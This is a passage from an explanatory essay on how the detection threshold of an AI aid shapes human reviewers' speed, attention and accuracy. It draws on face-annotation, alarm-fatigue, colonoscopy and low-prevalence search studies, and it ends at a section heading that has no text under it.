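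After the AI was removed, both groups that had used one, including the zealous one, produced more annotations with very low recall than the group that had always worked by hand. The zealous group's worst results were on hard videos and came mostly from newcomers. Xu and colleagues think that the AI had raised the standard of some weak annotators' work, and that these annotators returned to their own standard without it. So an employer who withdraws an over-inclusive AI may see little change in average speed but still get some much worse work.

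The annotators' opinions were also mixed. After the first part, both groups with AI said it made the task easier. After the second part, they preferred the manual method in several respects, possibly because they had just been using it.

### Was it the threshold?

Either the thresholds or the trackers could explain the 20% difference in time between the two AI groups.

ByteTrack's design makes the tracker problem worse, because it relies on low-scoring detections. Its first pass matches high-scoring boxes to existing tracks. Its second pass tries to continue the remaining tracks with low-scoring boxes, which often come from blurred or partly hidden objects. By default, boxes count as high-scoring above 0.6. The restrained AI had already discarded everything below 0.8, so at the default setting the second pass would have had no boxes to match.

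Zhang and colleagues compared their method, ByteTrack, with SORT, an older tracker that links boxes by predicted motion in a single pass. On a set of pedestrian videos, SORT mixed up objects' identities 291 times and ByteTrack 159 times. A restrained AI with a severely weakened second pass would probably lose faces whenever something briefly covered them, and the annotator would have to repair each broken track, which is slow. Part of this work results from how the two programs were combined, and a different tracker could have avoided that part at the same threshold.

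Xu and colleagues built a new tracker because they had seen problems with ByteTrack in their pilot studies, but they gave it only to the zealous AI. They acknowledge this difference and attribute part of the decline in skills to it, but still present the comparison mainly as one between high precision and high recall. Xu's doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Facilitating Human-AI Teaming for Real-World Computer Vision Tasks* (2024), reports the same experiment and warns about "ill-suited AI counterparts", which fits either explanation. To separate the effect of the threshold from that of the tracker, someone would have to run both thresholds with both trackers, or at least use the new tracker for both.

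The comparison between the zealous AI and no AI is more reliable. These two groups worked at the same speed in the second part, so they were probably well matched, and the 30% saving is unlikely to come from faster annotators. But this comparison doesn't show what the low threshold contributed.

The statistics also make the results look more certain than they are. The tests treat each annotated video as a separate observation, for a total of well over a thousand, but there were only about 26 annotators per group on average. A slow annotator is slow on most of their 24 videos. An analysis that accounted for this would give wider margins of error, and some of the weaker findings, such as the newcomers' gain in recall, might no longer be statistically significant.

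#### Excluded work and the answer key

Xu and colleagues excluded about 15% of the submissions, and one veteran had produced most of the low-quality work. Excluding careless work is reasonable, but it may have affected the groups unequally. Someone who makes no effort without an AI submits a nearly empty video, which is easy to spot, while someone who makes no effort with an AI can still submit annotations with an F1 above 90%. Xu and colleagues concede that they could not tell such people from those who were satisfied with the AI's boxes. If some of them stayed in the sample, the AI groups would look faster than careful reviewers would be, though not necessarily more accurate.

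The answer key came from the participants' own annotations, so a face that nobody marked doesn't count as missed, and every group's true recall may be lower than reported. Two of the three groups started from boxes drawn by the same detector. If their work shaped the answer key, the key may have favoured the detector's way of placing boxes and put the manual group at a disadvantage. This bias should matter less when comparing the two AI groups.

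### How large is the difference in cost elsewhere?

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment as of late 2026, but several projects have timed the two kinds of work its argument depends on.

In *We don't need no bounding-boxes*, Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues (2016) asked people only whether a box on a still image was right or wrong. Each answer took 1.6 seconds, whereas drawing a box for ImageNet, a well-known image collection, had taken 42. Checking boxes instead of drawing them cut total annotation time to between a ninth and a sixth of what drawing required.

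Much of that gap came from a slow way of drawing. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) divides the 42 seconds into 25.5 for drawing the box, 9.0 for verifying its quality and 7.8 for checking whether the image contained other objects to annotate. The Open Images annotators clicked the outermost points of the object instead of the imaginary corners of a box, and took 7.4 seconds per box.

This changes how many false suggestions are worth showing, because the break-even precision is 1/α, where α is again the number of checks that take as long as one addition. The results below assume that a check takes 1.6 seconds and that the annotator would otherwise draw every missing object.

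| Time to add a box | Additions cost as much as | Extra suggestions save time if at least |
|---|---|---|
| 42 seconds | 26 checks | 4% are correct |
| 25.5 seconds | 16 checks | 6% are correct |
| 7.4 seconds | 5 checks | 22% are correct |

The percentages are rough because the figures come from different projects and annotators. But they show that a better drawing tool weakens the case for a low threshold, at least in terms of time. More recent timings are closer to the last row. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), reviewing an image for one class of object took 1.29 to 3.47 seconds on average, depending on the dataset, and handling a box took 6.29 to 11.59 seconds. The box timings include existing boxes that the annotator only corrected or accepted, so drawing a new one probably takes longer.

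Adding now takes even less work in video. Annotators for *SAM 2* (2024), a model that outlines objects in video, at first outlined the object separately in each frame, which took 37.8 seconds per frame. Once the model could carry an outline from one frame to the next, the average fell to 4.5 seconds. *EgoEMS* (2025), a dataset of emergency medical work filmed from the wearer's viewpoint, describes a similar tool for privacy. A reviewer marks a missed face by hand, and the software tracks and blurs it through the rest of the video.

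With such a tool, adding a face may take one box and a quick check instead of a series of boxes, while deleting a wrong track still takes two clicks. The annotators in the face experiment had only interpolation, so the zealous AI's advantage might well be smaller if the experiment were repeated with current software. It would probably not vanish, because a tracker cannot follow a missing face until the annotator notices and marks it.

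#### The hours spent watching

Searching can take more time than fixing anything. *Ego4D* includes an account of how a team at Carnegie Mellon University removed faces, number plates and other private details from 500 hours of video. Commercial software found most of them, and people did the rest:

| Step | Hours of video | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| First viewing, to find videos with private details | 500 | 250 |
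| Removing false boxes | 115 | 115 |
| Second viewing, to find missed details | 115 | 115 |
| Adding the missed details | 35 | 50 |
| Final viewing | 500 | 250 |

Adding boxes took 1.4 hours per hour of video and removing them took one hour, a much smaller difference than comparing two clicks with hundreds of frames would suggest, though a tracker helped with the additions. The team doesn't report how many boxes people added or removed, so we can't calculate the time per box. The three viewings took 615 of the 780 hours. A lower threshold would have saved some of the 50 hours spent on additions but increased the 115 spent on removals. As with the legal team's unmarked documents, the large saving would have come from skipping a viewing.

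The annotators in the face experiment spent about an hour on 30 seconds of video even without any false boxes to remove, so drawing took up a far larger share of their time. A zealous AI is most useful in this situation.

#### Results that point the other way

AI suggestions do not always save time. In the video annotation for *SAM 3*, people who started from the model's proposals found 9% more objects but were 40% slower than people who started without them. Suggestions also raised recall in the face experiment, but there they saved time. Outlines need more precise correction than boxes, which may partly explain the difference.

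*SAM 3* reports a different result for still images, where trained AI verifiers did both rounds of checking and people made only the corrections. This doubled the annotation rate for food and drink, a subject area on which neither the model nor the verifiers had been trained. If an AI can also reject false suggestions, a person may never see most of them, and the choice of threshold then affects their workload much less.

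Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage*, gave 18 volunteers video that a model had already labelled. Annotation time fell by 35% for 13 of them (72%), but the other five did not benefit in the same way. The researchers did not vary the threshold, so the test supports using AI suggestions but does not show whether many or few work better.

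### When the result should carry over

Xu and colleagues argue that the AI should be tuned to avoid the errors that people find harder to correct, provided two conditions hold. Either recall or precision must matter far more than the other in the task, and the people must be much better at correcting one kind of error than the other. If false suggestions are harder to correct than missing ones, the restrained AI is the better choice by the same reasoning. Rejecting false suggestions could be hard during a colonoscopy, for example, because the doctor has to judge each mark while the camera is moving.

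The two conditions can also conflict. If precision matters more but people can remove false items quickly and reliably, a zealous AI might still be best, since the final precision depends on what remains after review. It might not be if people reject items quickly but often make mistakes. The conditions did not conflict in the face experiment, because recall was both the more important measure and the one that took more effort to improve.

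Xu and colleagues name further limits. Almost everyone recognises faces easily, so annotators differ less in this task than they would in one that needs expert knowledge. These annotators were professionals, and results from casual online workers would probably vary more. Face detectors are also very good, and the researchers leave open how poor an AI's suggestions can get before a person and an AI together stop doing better than either alone.

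Even good detectors reach a point where a longer list adds little. *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation* (2026) describes a system that blurs faces and number plates in street scenes without human review. The researchers found that EgoBlur, an existing blurring tool, missed many objects at its default threshold of 0.9, so they also tested it at 0.5. Their own system ignored faces smaller than 8 pixels. Removing that limit detected a few more faces but produced about five times as many false detections. Deleting each false detection would take an annotator only two clicks, but a face of 8 pixels is hardly recognisable, so the annotator would delete many boxes for almost no gain in privacy.

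## What false suggestions do to attention and trust

An annotator can delete a false box with two clicks. For false suggestions, the time estimates so far include only the seconds it takes to dismiss them. But each one also interrupts the reviewer, and after enough of them the reviewer may respond to later suggestions more slowly or less carefully, even when they are correct. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. In hospitals, where staff hear alarms all day, the usual term is alarm fatigue or alert fatigue.

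The cry-wolf effect would lower *a*, the acceptance rate for correct suggestions in the formula for team recall. The size of the drop matters, because the over-inclusive policy in the running example stays ahead until *a* falls from 0.95 to about 0.84.

Most experiments on the subject use alarms. An alarm sounds at a moment the person did not choose, often during another task, so it is more disruptive than an entry on a list.

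### Compliance and reliance

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes compliance with a warning system, which is acting on its alerts, from reliance on it, which is taking the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is there. A lawyer who dismisses most suggestions has low compliance, and one who keeps searching the unmarked documents has low reliance.

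Compliance and reliance can also be too high. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) explain in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* that a person can comply too much by accepting every alert without checking it, or rely too much by not looking whenever the system is silent. They prefer these terms to "trust" because they describe visible behaviours. What people say about their trust is a poor guide to what they do. Some have reported trusting an automated system and then chosen to do the task by hand, while others have used systems they said they distrusted.

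Ideally, compliance would depend only on the AI's precision, and reliance only on the share of unmarked documents that really are irrelevant. Reviewers would then get more false suggestions from an over-inclusive AI but could worry less about unmarked documents, because it leaves so few relevant ones unmarked.

Compliance can be low without any harm. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* measures it as the share of all the aid's alerts that the screener confirms, so a good screener's compliance falls when more alerts are false. If the legal reviewer accepts 95% of correct suggestions and 10% of false ones, compliance is about 53% under the over-inclusive policy and 87% under the conservative one, although the reviewer is equally careful in both cases. Detecting a cry-wolf effect requires looking at responses to correct alerts alone.

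### An alarm that is wrong almost half the time

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that the researchers had made hard to read. The students had to judge whether the gauge's value was outside a permitted range, which changed every 30 seconds. The value was out of range in 40 of the 80 trials.

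One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. Its precision was 56%, close to that of the over-inclusive AI in the running example. The fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but caught only 8 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Many false alarms | Many misses |
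|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Seconds to respond after a correct alarm | 0.91 | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Sensitivity to failures (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

The time for the group without an alarm comes from the matching trials.

After a correct alarm, students who were used to false alarms took about four times as long to respond as those with the perfect alarm, and longer than students with no alarm. They still confirmed 93% of the correct alarms, compared with 100% in the group whose alarm missed failures. The long delay suggests that they checked the gauge each time before agreeing, but they also agreed with 35% of the false alarms.

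With these rates, the formula for team recall gives 93% for the group with many false alarms, whose alarm found all the failures, and 96% for the group with many misses, whose alarm found a fifth of them. The second group reached 96% because its members caught 95% of the failures for which no alarm sounded. They also reported fewer failures that had not happened, about 7 in the 40 normal trials compared with about 12 in the first group.

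This depended on having only one gauge to watch, with a failure in every second trial. A lawyer with 920 unmarked documents cannot find 95% of the relevant ones unaided. The slower response and the seven-point gap in acceptance probably do carry over. A seven-point drop in *a* would not, by itself, eliminate the over-inclusive policy's lead in the running example.

#### Doubt about the silence too

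The alarm with many false alarms never missed a failure, so the students who used it could have ignored the gauge whenever the alarm was silent, but they apparently kept checking it. Before any alarm had sounded in a trial, their average error with the joystick was 243 units, compared with roughly 100 to 130 in the groups with a perfect alarm or no alarm. The group with many misses averaged 182, which was not significantly different from 243. Misses lowered only reliance, while false alarms lowered compliance as well.

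Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations. The alarm with many false alarms sounded 72 times and the one with many misses only 8 times, so the interruptions alone may have disturbed the joystick task. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, and people may conclude from them that the system is generally bad. Or the students may have been glancing at the gauge in advance to judge the next alarm faster, although their decisions actually took longer.

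How noticeable the errors are cannot fully explain why people make less use of aids prone to false alarms. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, cite evidence that people do this even when false alarms and misses are equally easy to perceive. They also tested, in a simulated baggage search, whether people favour an aid that shares their own leaning towards raising or withholding an alarm, and found no such tendency.

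### Where pilots looked after an alert

*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) used eye tracking to show where the delay comes from. In the experiment, 39 student pilots flew a simulated drone, searched the ground for targets and watched gauges for system failures, of which there were ten. One imperfect alert gave three false alarms and missed one failure, and the other gave one false alarm and missed three failures.

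| | No alert | Perfect alert | More false alarms | More misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, low workload | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Seconds to respond, high workload | 11.5 | 4.8 | 23.3 | 14.8 |
| Seconds until first look at the gauges, high workload | 19 | 4.5 | 16 | 4.0 |
| Share of viewing time on the gauges, low workload | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |

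When the pilots were busy inspecting a target, those with more false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert. Pilots with no alert took 19 seconds to look after a failure began, so the alert was hardly attracting attention. The pilots with more false alarms also spent about seven seconds longer on the gauges before responding than those with the perfect alert.

Pilots whose alert had more misses responded to it immediately but kept checking the gauges between alerts. They found 61% of the ground targets, compared with 75% for pilots whose alert had more false alarms and 89% for pilots without an alert, though these differences were only marginally significant. The pilots with more false alarms watched the gauges about as much as those with no alert, so their alert did not save them any attention either.

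Three false alarms were enough for this, even though at least two-thirds of the alerts were correct. The researchers had told the pilots in advance which error to expect, so what the pilots were told may have done as much damage as the alert's actual errors. The detection figures are also based on only a handful of failures per pilot. In the cockpit experiments by Wickens and Colcombe, the alert with more false alarms did better, so the harm from false alarms evidently depends on more than their number.

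### Drivers who ignored the warning

False alarms can also make a warning useless but not harmful. In Song and Wolfe (2026), *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, drivers watched short dashcam videos and reported hazards. In the first experiment, every video contained a hazard, and a beep warned of 80% of them. Drivers located the hazard faster when they heard the beep, by roughly 400 milliseconds if it came half a second early.

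In the second experiment, half the videos contained no hazard, and the beep sometimes sounded in those too. It was right 80% of the time for one group of drivers and 50% for the other. The beep neither improved nor worsened either group's speed or accuracy in spotting hazards, so the drivers seem to have ignored it.

Song and Wolfe blame the false alarms, but hazards were also less common in the second experiment. The drivers also located about 93% of hazards correctly, which left little room for the beeps to help. Both experiments tested attentive people with nothing else to do, and a beep might be more useful to a distracted driver.

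Song and Wolfe also review driving-simulator studies in which false alarms did little harm. In some, warnings with a false alarm rate above 20% still made drivers brake sooner than they did with no warning. In others, drivers complied about equally with warnings that had different false alarm rates. In one study, false alarms even helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore an oversensitive system coped better when it missed a real danger. Several of these studies gave drivers eight or fewer false alarms per session, whereas Song and Wolfe gave at least 20.

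Song and Wolfe report that false alarms with a visible cause, which they call "unnecessary" alarms, reduce compliance less than those without one. For example, a car may warn the driver about a pedestrian who stands at the kerb but does not cross. Similarly, reviewers might be more willing to keep following an AI's suggestions if it wrongly marks a document that mentions the right company in the wrong year than if it marks an unrelated document, such as a lunch menu.

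People can lose trust in an aid without performing worse. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, had military personnel search sonar images for threats over more than 24 hours without sleep. An imperfect aid marked possible targets. Over three sessions with the aid, trust in it declined but detection accuracy held steady. The participants never worked without the aid while tired, so it may not be the reason their accuracy held. Trust may have fallen because of lack of sleep or because of the growing number of errors they had seen.

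### Two detection systems in colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor slowly withdraws a camera through the bowel, looking for polyps (growths on the bowel wall). Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. Detection software analyzes the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The usual measure of success is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

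*A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* (Chung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) followed 3,047 patients at a health-check centre of Seoul National University Hospital. Eight experienced doctors examined them without AI, with a system that produced many false boxes, or with one that produced few.

| | No AI | Noisier system | Quieter system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,591 | 763 | 693 |
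| False-positive rate per frame of test video | – | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Test polyps found by the AI alone | – | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 44.3% | 43.4% | 50.4% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Average withdrawal time, minutes | 8.5 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Non-true lesion resection rate | 23.8% | 29.2% | 21.3% |
| Non-true lesions per colonoscopy | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

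After adjustment for age, sex and inspection time, the detection rate with the quieter system was, in relative terms, 11% higher than without AI and 17% higher than with the noisier system. The rate with the noisier system did not differ significantly from the rate without AI. Average withdrawal time was the same in both AI groups, so the extra false boxes did not measurably slow the doctors. If those boxes caused the difference in detection, they led to more missed adenomas.

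Chung and colleagues suspect a cry-wolf effect like the one seen with hospital monitors. In one study they cite, 80% of alarms during heart operations led to no treatment.

Both systems found every polyp in the test videos, so the noisier system's false boxes came with no gain in recall to offset a loss of attention. The quieter system was better, rather than the same system at a higher threshold, so this is not a comparison between an over-inclusive policy and a conservative one.

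#### How the patients were divided

In Chung and colleagues' study, the routine schedule assigned patients to twelve examination rooms, six of which had AI equipment, so the patients were not randomised. The doctors worked with and without both systems about equally often. They knew when they were using AI but not that the study was about false alarms. The patient groups were similar in age, sex and how well the bowel had been cleaned.

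In the year before the study, the doctors' adenoma detection rates ranged from 37.9% to 54.8%, a much wider gap than the one between the two systems. The published figures imply that the doctors with higher rates performed 58% of the examinations without AI, 68% of those with the noisier system and 70% of those with the quieter one. Giving all three groups the same mix of doctors changes the results little, with detection rates of 44.3% without AI, 43.0% with the noisier system and 49.7% with the quieter one.

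Differences in how the two systems were trained are a bigger problem. The developers trained the quieter one on images of 8,756 polyps and the noisier one on images of 3,121, though with more images of each. The quieter system's advantage was clearest for flat and small adenomas and for those in the upper part of the colon. Fewer distractions could explain this, but so could training on a wider variety of polyps. A perfect score on 80 test polyps does not rule out the training explanation, since a system that misses 3% of polyps would still have about a one-in-eleven chance of finding all 80. The test may also have contained few of the polyps that doctors overlook, because someone had to find each polyp before it could become a test clip.

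The noisier system marked a polyp about half a second after it came into view, compared with one second for the quieter system. This advantage makes the noisier system's poor result harder to explain without the false boxes, but the study cannot isolate their effect.

#### Boxes too brief to notice

Many false boxes vanish almost immediately. Chung and colleagues counted them in 50 minutes of test video.

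| Duration of the false box | Noisier system | Quieter system |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 seconds | 22 | 41 |
| 0.1 to 1 second | 117 | 11 |
| 1 to 2 seconds | 23 | 9 |
| More than 2 seconds | 2 | 1 |

The noisier system produced 164 false boxes in total and the quieter one 62. The eye and brain need about 0.1 to 0.15 seconds to process an image, so a doctor will probably overlook the shortest flashes. Without them, the counts fall to 142 and 21, a much larger relative difference. At those rates, an average 7.6-minute inspection would contain about 22 noticeable false boxes with the noisier system and three with the quieter one.

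Chung and colleagues suggest that keeping false boxes of any duration below ten per colonoscopy might help doctors accept these systems. They base this on experience rather than a test of different levels. The quieter system would produce about nine by the same calculation.

#### Unnecessary removals

A doctor cannot always tell by looking whether a marked spot is harmless, and may remove it to be safe. Among patients who had tissue removed, the share in whom none of it was clinically significant (the non-true lesion resection rate) was 26% higher with the noisier system than without AI, after adjustment.

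But the number of insignificant lesions removed per colonoscopy was practically the same with both systems, 0.54 and 0.53. With the quieter system, more patients also had an adenoma removed, so they weren't counted among those who had only insignificant lesions removed. The noisier system therefore led to more patients having only needless removals, but there is little evidence that it led to more needless removals overall.

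The increase occurred mainly among the doctors with higher detection rates. Of their patients who had something removed, 30.1% had nothing significant removed with the noisier system, compared with 22.6% without AI. Chung and colleagues guess that these doctors are more vigilant and so follow up more alerts. They were acting on false alerts, whereas in the cry-wolf effect people ignore true ones. Both can happen in the same examination if the doctor attends to a false box and overlooks something elsewhere.

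### Noisy systems that still help

Other colonoscopy studies give less reason to worry about false boxes. Chung and colleagues cite earlier analyses that counted 27 per colonoscopy, mostly caused by the bowel wall. Only 1.6 of them were relevant, and they added about 1% to withdrawal time. Those analyses reused recordings from an existing trial and did not examine whether false boxes affected polyp detection, so the 1% measures only added time, not any effect on attention.

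*Beyond White-Light Colonoscopy* (Spataru, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) reviews a randomised trial of 560 patients in Italy and Taiwan. Doctors in both groups filled the bowel with water during insertion to clean it, but only one group used AI. The AI produced an average of 27.3 false alerts per colonoscopy, about 20 for each adenoma the doctors found. Doctors nevertheless found an average of 1.39 adenomas per patient with AI and 1.05 without it. Withdrawal times and the number of harmless lesions removed were similar in both groups. However, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma did not rise significantly, and the researchers stopped the trial early because the results were good, which tends to exaggerate a benefit.

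An Australian study in the same review had a worse outcome. Adding AI to an image-enhancing mode lengthened withdrawal by nearly a minute and raised the proportion of removed polyps that were harmless from 16.6% to 27%, while the number of adenomas found stayed the same. The developers had trained the AI on ordinary images, and the researchers suspected that the enhanced colours caused extra false alerts but did not test this. They compared their patients with earlier ones, so other changes over time may have contributed.

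A low number of false alerts does not guarantee better detection. In *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, Maas, Rath and colleagues (2024) randomised patients at seven hospitals and analysed 497. The AI produced a median of two false positives per examination, yet the adenoma detection rate was 38.4% with it and 37.7% without. The trial was too small to exclude a gain of up to nine percentage points or a loss of nearly eight.

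The count included only false boxes that stayed on screen for more than three seconds. By that definition, the noisier Seoul system would have had at most two false boxes in 50 minutes of video. Published counts of false alerts are therefore little use for comparing systems unless they use the same definition.

*Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) combined 48 randomised trials with 38,986 patients and 16 AI systems. Ten systems significantly improved the adenoma detection rate. The three with the most reliable evidence had relative improvements of 15%, 18% and 26%, but their uncertainty ranges overlapped so much that none was clearly better than the others.

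If false alerts regularly cancelled the benefit of AI, some noisy products would probably stand out as failures. Chung and colleagues cite a test of three commercial systems on the same videos, with false-positive rates from 0.63% to 3.80%, so the noisier Seoul system was not unusual. But Shinozaki and colleagues did not analyse false-positive rates, and nearly all their evidence compares AI with no AI rather than one system with another. Those wide ranges could hide a difference as large as the one in Seoul.

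Chung and colleagues argue that trials may conceal the cry-wolf effect because doctors work under ideal conditions, with selected patients and less time pressure. Several studies of routine use have found no improvement from AI, which fits this explanation, but doctors in trials may also look harder because they know researchers are watching. Settling the question would require randomising patients between two thresholds of the same system.

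### What separates the cases

The evidence is clearest for the effect of workload. The drone pilots detected every failure when they had little to do, whichever alert they used. When they were busy, the group with more false alarms missed more than half of the failures. An endoscopist who is steering a camera and inspecting a moving image cannot put off an alert, but a lawyer with a list of suggestions can usually finish a paragraph or take a break before returning to one, unless a deadline prevents this.

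The effect of a false alert depends partly on how long it lasts. A box that disappears within a tenth of a second does no harm because nobody sees it, and one that sits on an obvious fold of the bowel wall for a second may take only a glance to dismiss. The doctor has to make a decision when a false box stays long enough to attract attention and the spot beneath it looks plausible. Suggestions on a list don't disappear, so the reviewer has to deal with all of them.

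The third difference is how easily the person can tell that an alert is false. The students in the joystick experiment had to do mental arithmetic to check an alarm, while the annotators in the face experiment only had to see that a patch of wall was not a face. In colonoscopy, a doctor can dismiss some false boxes at a glance but has to remove tissue and send it to a pathologist to rule out others.

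Obvious mistakes are easy to reject and may do little harm to the work, but they may also lower trust in the system. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment in which an aid's mistakes on easy targets lowered trust in it, even though it handled the difficult ones perfectly. In another experiment, baggage screeners found threats more accurately when the aid's false alarms fell on objects that looked quite unlike a threat.

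No single level of precision marks the point where false alerts become harmful. Wickens and colleagues put the limit for useful automation at about 70% reliability, and Drnec and colleagues report that most people keep using and benefiting from a system that errs predictably and in no more than about 30% of cases. Those figures come from tasks where real events are common. In the trial in Italy and Taiwan, false alerts far outnumbered adenomas, but the AI still helped. When targets are rare, requiring 70% precision would exclude nearly every over-inclusive system, including some that work.

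## What reviewers miss when the AI stays silent

In the running example, the conservative policy leaves 28 relevant documents for the reviewer to find alone, and the over-inclusive policy leaves 4. The addition rate, *d*, determines how many of them reach the final set. Most calculations so far have set it at one half, which may be optimistic because the remaining documents are rare, and people tend to miss rare things. The suggestions can also make people search less.

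### Rare targets

The first problem is that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this in 2005 by asking people whether a display contained a target and varying the share of displays that did. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) reports that people missed 7% of the targets when 50% of displays contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

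Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. The usual explanation is that people who rarely find a target stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one. Wanting stronger evidence is reasonable when the odds of a target are low. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), however, attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they examined how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for common or rare targets.

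A particular kind of target can be rare even if targets in general are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 different illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

An AI makes the remaining targets even rarer. Only about 3% of the legal team's unmarked documents are relevant under the conservative policy and 0.5% under the over-inclusive one, so the team faces a low-prevalence search under either policy. The effect of low prevalence is probably stronger under the over-inclusive policy, but there it can make the team miss at most four documents.

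#### A test in a working clinic

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether experts miss rare targets in their everyday work. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the workload of 14 radiologists at a large hospital. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing. Nine months later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours, knowing they were in a study.

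The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the later session. In the later session, all six readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the later session, a difference that could be due to chance.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation cannot explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when they believe a patient's health depends on it. But calling back a healthy woman has no consequences in a study, so the readers may have been more willing to report a doubtful spot in the study than in the clinic, which would also produce fewer misses and more false alarms. A cleaner experiment would need either a screening clinic where half the patients have cancer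 or a laboratory session with thousands of normal images, and neither is practical. The mammograms also came with marks from detection software, which evidently did not prevent the misses.

The low-prevalence effect has proved hard to remove. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed attempts, such as making people wait before they answer or showing them which parts of the display they have not looked at. In the paper's first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter that appeared in a tenth of the displays. They found it more often when the researchers mixed in extra displays with a known target and pointed it out afterwards. Later experiments showed that this mostly helped with targets that resembled the planted ones. To use the method on AI output, a team would have to plant items similar to those the AI overlooks,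 and may not know what those look like.

### How marks shorten a search

A mark on an image attracts the viewer's eye and also gives the viewer a reason to expect less elsewhere. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, tested both effects with 163 people, nearly all of them online. Participants searched for a letter T among Ls on a noisy background that imitated breast tissue, and a third of the displays contained a T.

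One group saw no marks. The other two groups often saw a red circle around one of the letters. When there was a T, the circle was on it 75% of the time in one group and 25% in the other, and otherwise it was on an L. The researchers did not tell people how accurate the circles were.

| | No marks | Less accurate marks (25%) | More accurate marks (75%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found overall | 63% | 67% | 78% |
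| Found when the mark was on the target | – | 84% | 89% |
| Found when the mark was on another letter | – | 62% | 42% |
| Seconds to answer "absent" correctly, with a mark | – | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Seconds to answer "absent" correctly, without a mark | 4.4 | 4.4 | 3.5 |

People did much better with the more accurate marks than without them, but with the marks they gave up about a second sooner on displays without a target. When the mark was on the wrong letter, they found only 42% of the targets, 21 percentage points fewer than people without marks. This lowers *d* in the formula for team recall. The AI in this group left a quarter of the targets unmarked, so the fall in *d* lowered team recall by about five percentage points, roughly a quarter of what the marks would otherwise have added.

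Some of the early quitting made sense, because people with the more accurate marks had less reason to keep looking after they saw that a mark was wrong. The chance of a target elsewhere in the display was then 20%, compared with 43% for the less accurate marks. But if the target is a tumour, another second of searching is still worthwhile.

The more accurate marks had both higher precision and higher recall, so the experiment cannot show how people respond to a higher threshold, which raises precision but lowers recall. If reviewers judge an AI mainly by the mistakes they can see, a conservative AI will seem trustworthy and they may search less, although it leaves more for them to find. Reviewers who knew the AI's recall would instead search harder under the conservative policy. Moher and colleagues did not test this, and their displays without a mark never contained a target, so they could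 not measure what people miss when there is no mark.

### Misplaced and missing marks

Kunar did measure it, by showing mammograms to students from the University of Warwick. In each condition, the students looked at 1,000 images, 100 of which contained a cancer that Kunar had edited into a normal mammogram. Red boxes stood in for the software's suggestions.

| | With cancer | Without cancer |
|---|---|---|
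| Box on the cancer | 60 | – |
| Box somewhere else | 20 | 225 |
| No box | 20 | 675 |

This simulated AI had a recall of 60%. Its precision was about 20%, because only 60 of its 305 boxes marked a cancer.

In all conditions, the students missed the fewest cancers when the box was in the right place, more when it was in the wrong place, and the most when there was no box. When the boxes appeared together with the image, students in the second experiment missed 6% of the correctly marked cancers and 29% of cancers overall. They therefore missed about 40% of the cancers with a misplaced box or no box if the overall figure weights the three groups equally, or about 64% if it counts every cancer equally.

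Kunar attributes this to over-reliance, where people defer to the marks instead of using their own judgement and so do badly when the marks fail. But the experiments had no condition without boxes, so they don't show how many of the unmarked cancers the students would have found on their own.

The students only had to say whether an image contained a cancer, not where it was. If a student answered yes because of a box in the wrong place, the answer counted as correct. This may partly explain why students missed fewer cancers when the box was misplaced than when there was no box.

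#### When the marks appear

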